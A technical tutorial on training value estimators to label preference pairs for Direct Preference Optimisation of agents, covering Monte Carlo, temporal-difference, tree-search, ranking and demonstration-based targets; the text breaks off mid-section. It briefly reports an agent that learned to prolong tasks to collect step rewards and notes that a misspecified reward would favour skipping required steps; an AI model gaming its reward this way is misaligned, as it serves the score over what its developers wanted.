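# Labelling preference pairs with a learned value function for Direct Preference Optimisation

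## What it means to label actions with a value function

Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) trains an AI model from comparisons. Each comparison marks one of two outputs as better, and training makes the model more likely to produce outputs of that kind. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for language models as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, using comparisons made by people. Researchers have since used it to train agents, which are systems that act over many steps, such as robot arms, players of text games and language models that operate a web browser. For agents, the comparison is often between single actions in the middle of a task, and a training run produces far too many of these for people to rate by hand. One solution is to train a second model, called a value function, to predict how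 well the task will go after each action, and to label the action with the better prediction as the preferred one.

### States, actions and values

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn by trial and error. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) applies it to a household text game called ALFWorld. The agent receives a goal such as "heat mug and put it in cabinet" and has 30 turns to type commands such as "go to shelf 1" and read the game's replies.

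The *state* is the information the agent has at a given turn, which for Choudhury is the whole history of observations and actions. An *action* is one command, together with any reasoning the language model writes before it. The *policy* is the model in training, which assigns a probability to each possible action in a given state. The *reward* is a numerical score for what has just happened. In this game it is 1 when the agent completes the task and 0 at every other turn. The *return* is the total reward over a game, usually with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ a little below 1. With γ at 0.95, a success ten turns away counts for about 0.60.

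The remaining terms concern predictions of the return, and OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of its Spinning Up tutorial, has the standard definitions. The *Q-value* of an action is the return to expect if the agent takes that action now and follows a stated policy π from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,r_k \;\Big|\; s_t=s,\ a_t=a\Big]$$

The *state value* is the average of the Q-values in a state, with each action weighted by how often the policy takes it:

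$$V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

The *advantage* of an action is its Q-value minus the state value, so it is positive when the action is better than the policy's average in that state and negative when it is worse. If the only reward is a 1 for success and there is no discounting, an action's Q-value is the probability that the agent will succeed after taking it.

Suppose the agent still has to find the mug and has two candidate actions, A ("go to shelf 1") and B ("go to cabinet 1"). The *reference policy*, a frozen copy of the policy from before training, gives A a probability of 0.4 and B a probability of 0.6. A *value estimator* (or *critic*), a learned model that predicts Q-values, predicts 0.7 for A and 0.5 for B. With these invented numbers, the state value is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.58, which gives A an advantage of 0.12 and B an advantage of −0.08. The estimator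 therefore labels A as chosen and B as rejected, even though the reference policy gives B the higher probability.

The state value cancels out of the comparison, so A leads B by 0.2 whether one subtracts Q-values or advantages. An estimator that overestimates every action in a state by the same amount therefore still produces the right label.

The π in the formula is the policy that chooses the agent's later actions, and the Q-value depends on it. If this agent tends to walk past mugs on shelves, going to the shelf has a low Q-value, even if it would be a sensible move for a better player. The label "A beats B" therefore means that A is better than B if the agent keeps following its current policy afterwards.

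### The procedure, once through

A *preference pair* is two actions for the same state, one marked chosen and the other rejected. DPO trains the policy to make the chosen action more probable relative to the rejected one. It measures this change against a reference policy, and the parameter β controls how strongly DPO penalises departures from that policy.

Choudhury's system runs through the full cycle:

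1. The current policy plays many games, 10,000 per round in the main experiments, and the system records the states, actions and rewards.
2. A second model learns from those records to predict the Q-value of an action in a state.
3. The policy goes back to recorded states and proposes fresh candidate actions. Nobody has to carry them out.
4. The estimator scores the candidates, and the higher score wins.
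5. DPO trains the policy on the resulting pairs.
6. The new policy plays new games, and the cycle starts again with a newly fitted estimator.

The last step matters because the new policy reaches states that the old policy rarely reached, and the old estimator was trained on the old policy's games.

The cycle can also run without live play. In *Preferred-Action-Optimized Diffusion Policies for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2024) worked from a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour. For each recorded action, they sampled an alternative from a model that imitates the behaviour in the data, then used a learned Q-function to determine which of the two had the larger value. They said they did this because preference data normally takes a lot of human labour to produce. Similarly, in *NORA-1.5* (2025), a robot-control model proposes several short sequences of movements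 at each timestep, and a scoring model ranks them into winners and losers for DPO. The score relies on a world model, which predicts what an action will lead to, so it is similar to a Q-value but not strictly one.

The estimator's scores can also be used directly, without turning them into pairs. Choudhury also tests an agent that samples and scores 16 candidates at every turn and takes the one with the highest score, but it must repeat this work for as long as it is in service. Training on pairs builds the preference into the policy itself, so the agent doesn't have to sample and score candidates at every turn. Zhang and colleagues objected to earlier methods that weighted each recorded action by an exponential function of its Q-value, because this made training sensitive to errors in the size of the estimate. Their pairs record only which action scored higher.

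### Four sources of labels

The DPO training step is the same whether the labels come from a person, an AI judge, an automatic check of the final result or a value estimator. These sources differ considerably in cost and in what they can assess.

| Source | What it needs | What it can judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | A person's time for every comparison | Whatever a person can assess by looking, including taste and tone |
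| AI judge | A capable model and written instructions | Whether an output or action looks right |
| Outcome checker | A test for success, and attempts that have run to the end | Whether a whole attempt succeeded |
| Value estimator | Many past attempts with rewards, and a training run | A single action, before its result is in |

Originally, people labelled the pairs. Rafailov and colleagues describe a pipeline in which the reference policy writes two answers to each prompt and people say which they prefer. They note that these relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. But *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) points out that generating more candidates is cheap while human labels are expensive, so a developer on a budget has to choose which pairs to have labelled. For an agent with four candidates at each turn, there are six possible pairs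 per turn, 180 in a 30-turn game, and 1.8 million in 10,000 such games, all for a single round of training.

An AI judge removes that bottleneck. In *DPO Learning with LLMs-Judge Signal for Computer Use Agents* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o scored the next steps that a small computer-use model proposed, and the scores determined the pairs. For text, most of the popular preference datasets now consist of one strong model's ratings of other models' outputs, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Lambert also notes that such judges have known biases towards long answers and answers that resemble their own. In the mug game, a judge can apply general knowledge about where people keep mugs, but it has no record of how this particular agent fares after going to the shelf unless someone puts that in the prompt.

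Outcome checkers are harder to fool with a plausible-looking action because they test what happened. Code is the clearest example. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026), the DPO baseline uses a program that passes as the chosen answer and one that fails as the rejected answer. This approach works less well on long tasks. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that work through graphical interfaces, describes tasks of 50 to 200 steps with a reward only at the end. A failed attempt of that length contains many good steps, and the final reward of 0 does not show which step was bad.

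A checker can judge a single decision if the task is played out both ways. *Skill or Skip?* (2026) applies this to the choice of whether an agent should use a stored skill. It forks the task at that point, forces one branch to use the skill and the other to skip it, and ranks the two continuations by outcome and efficiency. This gives direct evidence about the decision, but it requires two continuations per label and is noisy. In the mug example, suppose the estimates are exactly right, so the agent succeeds 70% of the time after A and 50% of the time after B. If each branch is played once, both succeed or both fail half the time, and success alone can't rank the actions. Only A succeeds in 35% of trials and only B in 15%, so comparing success picks the wrong action in 30% of the trials where the outcomes differ.

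### Ranking an action before the game is over

The value estimator reduces that noise by pooling the results of many finished games. It learns to predict from the states and actions in those games whether each one ended in success or failure. If agents in similar situations went to the shelf in 100 games and succeeded in 70, and went to the cabinet in another 100 and succeeded in 50, a well-fitted estimator will score the two actions at about 0.7 and 0.5. These scores are forecasts based on past games, and the mug may well be in the cabinet this time.

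Because the estimator is a neural network and not a lookup table, it can also score states that never occurred in the records, provided they resemble recorded states closely enough for the forecast to apply. Most of the method's usefulness and a good part of its risk come from this ability.

This also distinguishes a value estimator from a reward model, which is easily confused with it. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a reward model, a verifier or a human signal scores a response that the policy has already generated, whereas a critic predicts the reward still to come. The term *process reward model* covers models that score the intermediate steps of a task. Some estimate Q-values, as Choudhury's does, and others only rate whether a step looks correct.

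*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) directly tests how well a critic can tell actions apart. At every step, a fixed policy proposed four candidate actions, the experimenters ran each distinct candidate for one step in a copy of the environment, and the critic valued the resulting states. Taking the action with the highest-valued next state raised the success rate to 70.4%, compared with 56.9% for a majority vote among the four candidates and 54.4% for a single sample. The critic had therefore learned something about intermediate steps that the policy was not using.

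Yet the same critic ordered only 57% of 195 differing pairs correctly, compared with 50% by chance. The median gap between the critic's two values was just 0.008, which suggests that most pairs were close to ties. Misordering a near-tie does little harm, which helps reconcile the two results. Accuracy was 53% for the half of pairs with the smallest gaps and 71% for the quarter with the largest. The critic was right on 11 of the 12 pairs in which one action succeeded in all three test continuations and the other in none. However, it had an easier task than many estimators because it was given each action's actual next state. An estimator that scores a proposed action from the current state alone must also predict the next state.

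### Where the human judgement goes

Nobody rates the individual pairs in this procedure, but human judgement still enters through the reward. Somebody decided that a heated mug in the cabinet earns a 1, and every Q-value is a prediction of that number. Choudhury warns that writing rewards by hand is laborious and easy to get wrong, because the reward has to capture every condition for success and failure. If the reward in the mug game required only that a mug be in the cabinet, and not that it be heated, a perfectly accurate estimator would rate skipping the microwave above using it, and the resulting labels would match the reward but not what the person wanted.

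When no one can write down a good reward, the usual substitute is demonstrations. Choudhury's second method, InversePRM, uses no outcome reward and instead trains the estimator to tell an expert's actions from the learner's. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) uses neither an outcome reward nor an estimator. At each step of an expert's recorded attempt, it samples four actions from the model being trained, discards any that are equivalent to the expert's action or make no sense as commands, and pairs the rest with the expert's action as rejected alternatives. Because the expert's action is always the preferred one, a different action that would have worked just as well can be rejected.

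The expert need not be human either. Choudhury's demonstrations came from another language model, which had itself learned with feedback from GPT-4o. Some value estimates also come indirectly from an AI's judgement. The estimator in *VEM* (2025) is formally a Q-function for actions in graphical interfaces, but its training data contain no rewards from any environment. GPT-4o labelled each recorded action 1 if it seemed likely, given the state, to help complete the task and 0 if it seemed counterproductive, and the Q-function learned to predict those labels. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists a similar case in mathematical reasoning. MCTS-DPO forms its pairs from high-valued and low-valued steps in a search tree, and those values depend on the model's evaluation of its own work.

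## Training the value estimator

An action's Q-value is the average over everything that could happen after it, but a recorded game contains only one of those outcomes. Developers therefore compute a *target* for each recorded action, which is an estimate of its Q-value, and fit the estimator to those targets. Methods differ mainly in how they compute the target, with a tradeoff between variance and bias. *Variance* is how much a target would change if the agent played again from the same point. *Bias* is the error that would remain after averaging over endless replays.

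### Averaging finished games

The most direct target is a Monte Carlo estimate: the average return of all recorded games that passed through the same state and action. Choudhury's main method, AgentPRM, stores every game in a table that it looks up by state and action. If $G(s,a)$ is the set of games that contain action $a$ in state $s$, the target is

$$\hat Q(s,a)=\frac{1}{|G(s,a)|}\sum_{i\in G(s,a)}\ \sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,r^{(i)}_k$$

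rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The estimator $Q_\phi$ then minimises a cross-entropy loss that treats the target as a probability. With $y$ for the target and $q$ for the estimator's output, the loss is

$$\mathcal L(\phi)=-\,\mathbb E\big[\,y\log q+(1-y)\log(1-q)\,\big]$$

If the agent went to the shelf in four identical situations and succeeded in three, the target without discounting is 0.75, and the loss is lowest when the network outputs that value.

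Averaging returns requires repeated visits, which are scarce. AgentPRM plays 10,000 games per round on 3,257 training tasks, or about three per task, so a typical action late in a game probably has only one return. Duan, Gatmiry and colleagues (2026) describe the same difficulty in *Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation*. Their agent, which Apple trains on live iOS apps, makes four or eight attempts per task and almost never sees an identical screen twice.

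Wang, Huzhang and colleagues (2026), in *Building Autonomous GUI Navigation via Agentic-Q Estimation and Step-Wise Policy Optimization*, do without the table. Their agent browses websites, and they label every step of an attempt 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. Good steps in a failed attempt also get a 0, but the labels are still unbiased estimates of each action's success rate under the policy that made the attempts. If an action's true success rate is $p$ and the network outputs $q$, the expected loss is $-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)$, which is smallest at $q=p$. With enough data, the network learns the same values from raw zeros and ones as from averages, because it averages across similar steps itself.

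Wang and colleagues hid the agent's written reasoning from the estimator so that it would score only the action, and they limited the history to the most recent steps. Of the window sizes they tried, from one step to ten, a single step worked best. Training with rewards from this estimator raised their 9-billion-parameter agent's score from 68.7% to 78.8% on the WebVoyager benchmark and from 52.7% to 64.0% on Online-Mind2Web, a more varied benchmark that supplied no training data. They trained the policy with group-based reinforcement learning, so these results support the estimator but don't test its use with DPO.

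Monte Carlo targets are unbiased only for the policy that generated the episodes. If a developer pools episodes from several versions of an agent, the targets reflect a blend of those versions' values. In *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents*, Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues (2025) had 80,000 attempts at fixing bugs in Python code, produced by successive versions of their agent. They included the version's name in the critic's prompt so that the critic could predict how each version would perform.

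### How many games a label needs

These averages are noisy. Suppose two actions have true success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, and a developer plays eight games from each. The success counts follow binomial distributions, so the better action has more successes in 56.3% of cases, the worse one has more in 25.5%, and they tie in 18.2%. If the developer discards the ties, 31% of the remaining labels are wrong.

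The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4+0.5\times0.5}{n}}=\frac{0.7}{\sqrt n}$$

for $n$ games per action. At eight games it is 0.25, two and a half times the gap that the developer is trying to detect. Bringing it down to 0.05 takes 196 games per action, and about 2% of labels would still be wrong. Four candidate actions at a single turn would then use up about 800 games, so AgentPRM's budget of 10,000 would cover a dozen turns.

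Labelling millions of pairs this way is infeasible. A learned estimator makes it feasible by sharing evidence between similar states, but its estimates are still noisy. In one of Choudhury's experiments with 10,000 games, the policy's success rate fell from about 64% to 32% and then climbed back. Choudhury attributes the drop to noise in the estimator.

The remedy in that experiment was to mix in a steadier signal. Choudhury took a second policy μ, which succeeded 65% of the time, and fitted its state values on 70,000 games. The new target was

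$$(1-\alpha)\,Q^{\pi}(s,a)+\alpha\,A^{\mu}(s,a)$$

with α at 0.5, where $A^\mu$ is the advantage under μ. Training became much more stable and reached 82%. The comparison isn't like for like, since the mixed target drew on many more games. It also changes what a label means. The state value of μ cancels between two actions in the same state, so the mixture ranks them by a weighted average of two Q-values, one for the agent carrying on by itself and one for μ taking over. The developer accepts some bias in exchange for less variance.

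### Searching from the same state

Tree search gets more evidence about a state by going back to it repeatedly. The usual method is Monte Carlo tree search, which the Go program AlphaGo made famous. The program starts at the current state and follows the tree of actions it has already explored, choosing at each point the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

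where $N$ counts visits and $c$ sets how much weight rarely tried actions get. At the edge of the tree it adds the available next actions, estimates their values and averages the results back into every action along the path. After many passes, each action has a visit count and an average value, which can serve as its Q-value. The visits are uneven by design. An action that looks poor early on gets few further visits, so the estimate for the rejected half of a preference pair is often the noisier one.

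In 2024, Xie and colleagues used such a search to generate preference signals for training a language model. Qin, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Agentic Memory for GUI Agent*, apply search to phone apps. GPT-4o first explores an app and builds a map of its screens and of where each action leads. The search then runs on the map, without touching the phone. Its targets come from a calculation that starts at the end of each path and works backwards:

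$$\hat Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\hat Q(s',a_j)$$

Here $s'$ is the next screen and $a_1,\dots,a_m$ are the actions available on it. The formula gives the probability of success if the agent takes action $a$ and then chooses actions at random.

Values for a random policy can help train a competent one. When actions have fixed effects and the only reward is 1 for success, always taking the action with the highest such value is optimal. A positive value means that success is still possible, so an agent that always chooses the highest value never makes success impossible. This guarantee does not extend to the ranking of the other actions. Suppose action A leads to a screen with two buttons and action B to a screen with ten, and only one button on each screen finishes the task. The values are 0.5 and 0.1, so a preference pair would mark B as rejected, even though an agent that can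 read the buttons would do equally well after either action.

Qin and colleagues also compared these graded targets with plain success-or-failure labels, using the same 3-billion-parameter model and search settings. The graded targets gave higher success rates, reaching 52.6% on the AndroidWorld benchmark and 86.1% on DroidTask. They attribute the difference to the coarseness of binary labels, which give every action on a successful path the same credit. But binary labels average out to the right values when there are enough of them, so much of the gain may come from the graded targets' lower variance, since each one already averages over a whole subtree.

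Search only works if the program can return to any intermediate state, which rules it out for many agents. Zainullina and colleagues explain that their software agent can't do this because it works inside a Docker container, an isolated environment with its own files and running programs. The tool for saving and restoring containers can't reliably preserve shared memory or background processes. Replaying the earlier commands in a fresh container is slow and may lead to a different state, because timing and other details vary. Monte Carlo averaging only requires the agent to restart tasks from the beginning. Duan and colleagues do this with snapshots of virtual phones, which take roughly 10 seconds to restore. A map like Qin and colleagues' avoids the need to restore states but goes out of date when the app changes.

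### Learning from the next prediction

Temporal-difference (TD) learning doesn't wait for the end of the game. Its target for an action is the immediate reward plus the estimator's own prediction for the next step:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{TD}}(\theta)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\Big[\big(Q_\theta(s,a)-r-\gamma\,Q_{\bar\theta}(s',a')\big)^2\Big]$$

The bar marks a slightly older copy of the network, which keeps the target from shifting at every update. Suppose the agent finds the mug, carries it to the microwave and then fails because it mistypes a command. A Monte Carlo target gives every step of that game a 0. A TD target scores the step that reached the microwave by how games usually go from there, and other records may show that they usually go well. TD targets therefore have lower variance, and they let the estimator combine the good opening of one game with the good ending of another. However,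 they also introduce bias. If the prediction for the microwave is 0.2 too high, the error passes back to the steps before it.

TD(λ) blends the two approaches. Its target is

$$G^\lambda_t=r_t+\gamma\big[(1-\lambda)\,Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})+\lambda\,G^\lambda_{t+1}\big]$$

Setting λ to 0 gives one-step TD, and setting it to 1 gives Monte Carlo. At λ = 0.7 and without discounting, the game's actual result has a weight of 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, in the target for an action ten steps before the end. The estimator's predictions for the steps in between make up the rest.

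Zainullina and colleagues tested several values of λ by using the critic to choose among four candidate actions at each step of a bug fix. A λ of 0.7 gave the highest success rate, ahead of both extremes. With that critic, their Qwen-based agent solved 32.4% of a 50-problem sample, compared with 22.8% without it. The critic also raised GPT-4o's success rate from 22.0% to 29.2%, although none of the critic's training data came from that model. The best λ depends on how noisy the returns are and how good the critic's predictions are, so 0.7 is only a starting point for a similar agent.

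In the same experiments, success rose as the discount factor γ approached 1. With a lower γ, the agent tended to skip steps such as reproducing the bug or running the tests. An example shows why. Suppose careful action A leads to success 60% of the time, twenty steps later, and hasty action B leads to success 50% of the time, ten steps later. At γ = 0.95, their values are 0.6 × 0.95²⁰ = 0.22 and 0.5 × 0.95¹⁰ = 0.30, so even an accurate estimator would label B as chosen, although A is the better action.

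No single discount factor suits every reward, however. Duan and colleagues rewarded individual steps as well as the final result. Without discounting, their agent learned to prolong tasks to collect more step rewards, so they discounted the step rewards with γ = 0.5 and left the final reward undiscounted.

### Working from a fixed dataset

TD learning can train on recorded data alone, so it is the usual choice when an agent can't collect new data. But the target includes the estimated value of a next action $a'$ proposed by the policy. If that action never appears in the data, nothing corrects its estimate, and an overestimate spreads through the targets to the estimates for earlier steps.

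Implicit Q-learning, which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine introduced, evaluates only recorded actions. It learns a state value $V$ with a lopsided squared error, the *expectile loss*:

$$\mathcal L_V=\mathbb E\big[\,|\tau-\mathbf 1(u<0)|\;u^2\,\big],\qquad u=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

It then fits $Q(s,a)$ to $r+\gamma V(s')$. At τ = 0.5 the loss gives the ordinary average. At τ = 0.9 it penalises a $V$ below a recorded Q-value nine times as heavily as one the same distance above. Suppose the two actions from the mug game, with Q-values of 0.7 and 0.5, make up 40% and 60% of the records for that state. The average is 0.58, but the 0.9 expectile is 0.67, close to the value of the better action. The estimator therefore approximates the value of picking the best recorded action, without estimating values for unrecorded ones. Its labels mark which option is better if the agent plays well from that point, an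 assumption that may be too optimistic for the policy in training.

Other methods make the value estimates deliberately pessimistic. Conservative Q-learning adds a term to the TD loss that lowers the values of actions the policy proposes and raises those of recorded actions. Choi and Xu (2026), in *RankQ*, object that this favours recorded actions even when they were bad. Zhang and colleagues, for example, build preference pairs by comparing each recorded action with a newly sampled alternative. A pessimistic critic would bias those comparisons towards the recorded action, and DPO would then train the policy to copy its data.

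### Why order matters more than accuracy

The label on a preference pair depends only on which of two estimates in the same state is higher. An error that shifts both estimates equally doesn't change the label, even if it is large, but a small error that differs between them can reverse it. For example, if the true success rates are 0.6 and 0.5 and the estimator predicts 0.54 and 0.56, each estimate is off by only 0.06, but the label is wrong.

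It is also easier to train an estimator to have a small average error than to rank actions correctly. Most of the variation in returns may come from how hard the task is and how far the agent has got, and an estimator can predict both without using the action. In the mug game, an estimator that outputs the state value of 0.58 for both actions has a root-mean-square error of about 0.10 but can't rank them.

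In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) built a predictor of this kind. It estimates the average reward a language model will earn on a prompt, and matches or beats a separate critic as large as the model. That suits its purpose of supplying a baseline for reinforcement learning, but two answers to the same prompt share the same true average, so an accurate predictor would give them the same score.

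The estimator ranks two actions correctly when each estimate is off by less than half the gap between their true values. Qin and colleagues use this condition in their analysis and bound the root-mean-square error over the states on the best path. This average error can be small even when the estimator orders one pair wrongly, so the useful test for labelling is the share of pairs it orders correctly.

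### Fitting the order directly

A developer can also train on comparisons from the start. Choudhury did this by collecting states in which the agent had tried more than one action, and keeping pairs whose average returns differed by at least a margin δ. The estimator then minimised

$$-\,\mathbb E\big[\log\sigma\big(Q_\phi(s,a_1)-Q_\phi(s,a_2)\big)\big]$$

where $a_1$ is the better action and σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. This loss depends only on differences. Adding any constant to all the scores in a state leaves it unchanged, so the estimator spends no effort on how hard the task is. The scores also lose their meaning as probabilities of success. They can rank actions within a state, but they can't show whether the agent is likely to succeed from there, and they can't serve as TD targets.

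Choudhury expected the pairwise version to do better, since judging an action against its alternatives seems easier than judging it on an absolute scale. But with 70,000 games, the two losses produced policies of about the same quality. Choudhury attributes this to the pairwise loss having far less data, because it can't use states the agent visited only once. If so, the experiment doesn't show which loss would do better with equal data. Rollout noise also affects pairwise training, because the estimator learns the wrong order if the averages rank two actions wrongly.

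RankQ gets around the shortage of comparisons by making them up. Choi and Xu train robots whose actions are lists of numbers, and for every action in a successful recording they generate worse alternatives. They add a little random noise, add twice as much, draw an action at random, or take one that belongs to a different state. The loss for each comparison is

$$\log\big(1+e^{\,Q(s,a^-)-Q(s,a^+)}\big)$$

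where $a^+$ is the action that should rank higher. The recorded action should beat all four alternatives, the slightly noisy action should beat the very noisy one, and the very noisy one should beat the random one. Even an action from a failed recording should beat a random one. RankQ adds these terms to the ordinary TD loss, so rewards can still correct a ranking that turns out to be wrong.

In simulation, Choi and Xu began with 200 recorded attempts per task and then let the robot practise. Its success rate at stacking cubes rose from 24% to 94%, while the best competing method reached about 30%. RankQ's advantage was smaller after training on a larger simulated dataset. Its best policy then stacked cubes on a real robot in 88.9% of 72 trials, compared with 84.7% for a calibrated version of conservative Q-learning, a difference of three trials.

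Choi and Xu also measured how often each critic scored a successful action above the four kinds of alternative. RankQ was the most accurate on all four. The two conservative methods were about as accurate as RankQ against random and very noisy actions. They were less accurate against actions from other states and slightly noisy actions, though they nearly caught up on the slightly noisy ones as training went on. TD learning alone was the least accurate and improved most slowly. RankQ had a clear advantage because it was trained on the same kinds of comparison used in the test. For DPO, the critic needs to rank two sensible actions that the policy might really take, and the test didn't measure how accurately it does this. The recipe also doesn't carry over easily to language, because a command such as "go to shelf 1" has no slightly noisy version.

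### Inferring values from demonstrations

All of these methods need a reward or at least a record of which attempts succeeded. InversePRM, Choudhury's method for learning from an expert's games, needs neither. It starts from an identity that links a one-step reward to Q-values:

$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E_{a'\sim\pi}\big[Q(s',a')\big]$$

If an action earns something, the value before it must exceed the discounted value after it by that amount. InversePRM treats the right-hand side as the score of a classifier that separates the expert's steps from the learner's. Writing $d=Q_\phi(s,a)-\gamma\,Q_\phi(s',a')$, the standard classification loss is

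$$\mathcal L(\phi)=-\,\mathbb E_{\text{expert}}\big[\log\sigma(d)\big]-\mathbb E_{\text{learner}}\big[\log(1-\sigma(d))\big]$$

For both expert and learner examples, the current policy supplies the next action $a'$, so the estimator predicts how well the learner would do from there, even after an expert's step. The learner's examples come from all its past versions. The result is a value function for an implicit reward for behaving like the expert.

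With 10,000 expert games, InversePRM raised the policy's score from 64.9% to 82.8% in one round and 86.6% in two, against 91.0% for the expert. Training the policy to imitate the same games gave 63.4%. Choudhury's explanation is that an imitator rarely sees how to recover after departing from what the expert would do, while InversePRM also learns from the learner's own games. InversePRM also improved faster than AgentPRM, which reached 73.9% after its first round, because the expert had already found the winning strategies. Its weakness is that it treats any difference from the expert as bad. If the expert always looks in cabinets first, the estimator may learn to give a lower score to checking the shelf first, even when that is just as good.

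### Choosing a method and starting it up

The choice depends largely on what the environment allows and on what the developer already has.

| Method | Main error in the labels | What it needs from the environment | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged returns | High variance when few games share a state | Restarts from the beginning | Many full games |
| Final-outcome labels | Highest variance per example | Restarts from the beginning | Enough attempts for the network to average over |
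| Tree search | Bias if the search plays differently from the agent | A return to any state, or an accurate map | Many branches per state |
| Temporal-difference learning | Bias from the estimator's own predictions | Nothing beyond existing records | Careful tuning |
| Pairwise ranking | Wrong order in the training comparisons | Several actions tried in the same state, unless the developer generates them | Discarded data |
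| Demonstrations | Bias towards the expert's habits | Restarts, for the learner's own games | Expert games |

For a software agent in a container, the natural options are final-outcome labels or TD(λ). TD learning with some protection against untried actions suits a robot with a fixed set of recordings. Text games and simulators that can save their state allow all six options, so the choice depends on the budget for games.

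Training the estimator can also take a lot of compute. Choi and colleagues note that a critic as large as the policy roughly doubles the compute needed for training, and they avoid this by fitting a linear regression to signals the policy has already computed. This regression only had to predict averages, so it may not be able to rank actions. The choice of loss also affects training time. In Choi and Xu's larger robot experiment, the conservative methods took about 20 hours to train and RankQ about 12, mostly because the conservative loss scores 20 sampled actions at each update and RankQ scores only four alternatives.

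A new estimator also needs some training before the policy starts to update. Duan and colleagues found that training both together from the beginning was highly unstable, because the critic's first predictions were uninformative and caused large, damaging policy updates. They froze the policy for the first 15 steps while the critic learned from the observed returns, then gave the critic a learning rate 100 times the policy's. Their critic predicts state values and can't label pairs, but the danger is at least as great for an estimator that does, because an untrained one ranks actions arbitrarily and hard labels don't distinguish arbitrary rankings from well-founded ones.

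Qin and colleagues had a related problem with search. An untrained estimator mostly guided the search into dead ends, which produced targets of 0. They therefore trained the estimator with a pairwise loss to prefer an expert's action over an irrelevant one on the same screen before letting it guide the search. Even so, in the early rounds it scored the best action about the same as the alternatives or lower, and it scored the best action clearly higher only after further rounds of training.

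## Choosing candidate actions and turning scores into pairs

A trained estimator can score any action in any state, but the developer still has to choose which actions to score and which scores to turn into labels. These choices can greatly affect the resulting policy. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) changed only the rule for ranking candidates, keeping the base model, critic, candidate pool and number of pairs the same. Policies trained with two of the rules scored 0.758 and 0.596 on a measure based on 16 samples. A third rule did best in a validation test of picking the single top candidate, but the policy trained on its pairs scored only 0.571. A rule can be good at finding the best action and still build poor pairs, because DPO also learns from the rejected action.

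### Where the candidates come from

Both actions in a pair need to start from the same state, or the label would partly reflect which state was easier. In *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models* (2024), for example, the two actions always share the same task and earlier steps.

Candidate actions usually come from the current policy, which Choudhury's system samples afresh in recorded states. The pairs then concern actions that the policy is likely to take. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) explain why this matters in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. In their analysis, a training step raises an action's probability if its true chance of winning a comparison is higher than the current policy implies, and lowers it if the true chance is lower. An action that appears in no pair gets no update. If the agent in the mug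 game keeps opening the fridge, but every pair compares the shelf with the cabinet, training doesn't directly change the probability of opening the fridge. In a neural network, though, training on a pair can also affect actions outside it. When Kim and colleagues trained a language model on a single pair, a response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely.

Their analysis assumes access to the true reward, so it includes the benefit of fresh samples but not the estimator's errors on actions outside its training data. Fresh sampling also helps little once the policy strongly favours one action. If that action has a probability of 0.95, four samples will all be the same 81% of the time, and ten samples 60% of the time. Sampling with more randomness produces more variety, but the extra actions are ones the policy would rarely take.

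When the agent can't collect new data, a developer can sample from a behaviour policy, a model that imitates the recorded actions. Zhang and colleagues drew their alternatives from one. The estimator learned from similar actions, so its scores for these candidates are more trustworthy. *Aligning Diffusion Behaviors with Q-functions for Efficient Continuous Control* (2024) makes the behaviour model μ the starting point for training, with the target policy

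$$\pi^*(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \mu(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$$

If μ never produces an action, the target policy gives it zero probability, however high its Q-value. This stops the policy from choosing strange actions with inflated scores, but it also rules out good actions that nobody recorded.

Preference pairs can be built from logged actions without sampling new ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a web agent whose developers look for two recorded attempts that reached the same page and then diverged. They pair an action that passed an automatic check with one that failed it. For example, if the goal was to set a task's priority to High, they pair setting it to High with setting it to Low. A value estimator could replace the check. The developers match attempts by web address, a fingerprint of the page's contents and the goal, so two attempts can count as being in the same state even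 if their earlier steps differed. This is harmless if those steps don't affect what follows. Exact matches can also be scarce, as Duan and colleagues found with their phone agent.

An expert's action can serve as the chosen action in a pair, as in *Agentic-DPO*. This adds good actions that the policy would seldom propose. To avoid rejecting alternatives that are just as good, the developer can score both actions with a value estimator and drop the pair if the expert's action doesn't score clearly higher.

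### The case for pairing the best with the worst

Ten candidates form 45 pairs, but a common rule keeps only one, which pairs the highest-scoring candidate with the lowest. The developers of the language model Qwen2 applied this rule to a reward model's scores, according to *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024). *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (Wulff, Tavella and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a robot arm, using a score that measures how well a written instruction matches the movement that follows it. The robot's movements were about as accurate as after supervised training, but its instructions shared fewer words with the human captions.

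The argument for extremes is that they make labels more accurate. Suppose the true values of the candidates in a state follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the estimator adds Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation, independent of the true values and across actions. The estimator then orders a random pair correctly 75% of the time.

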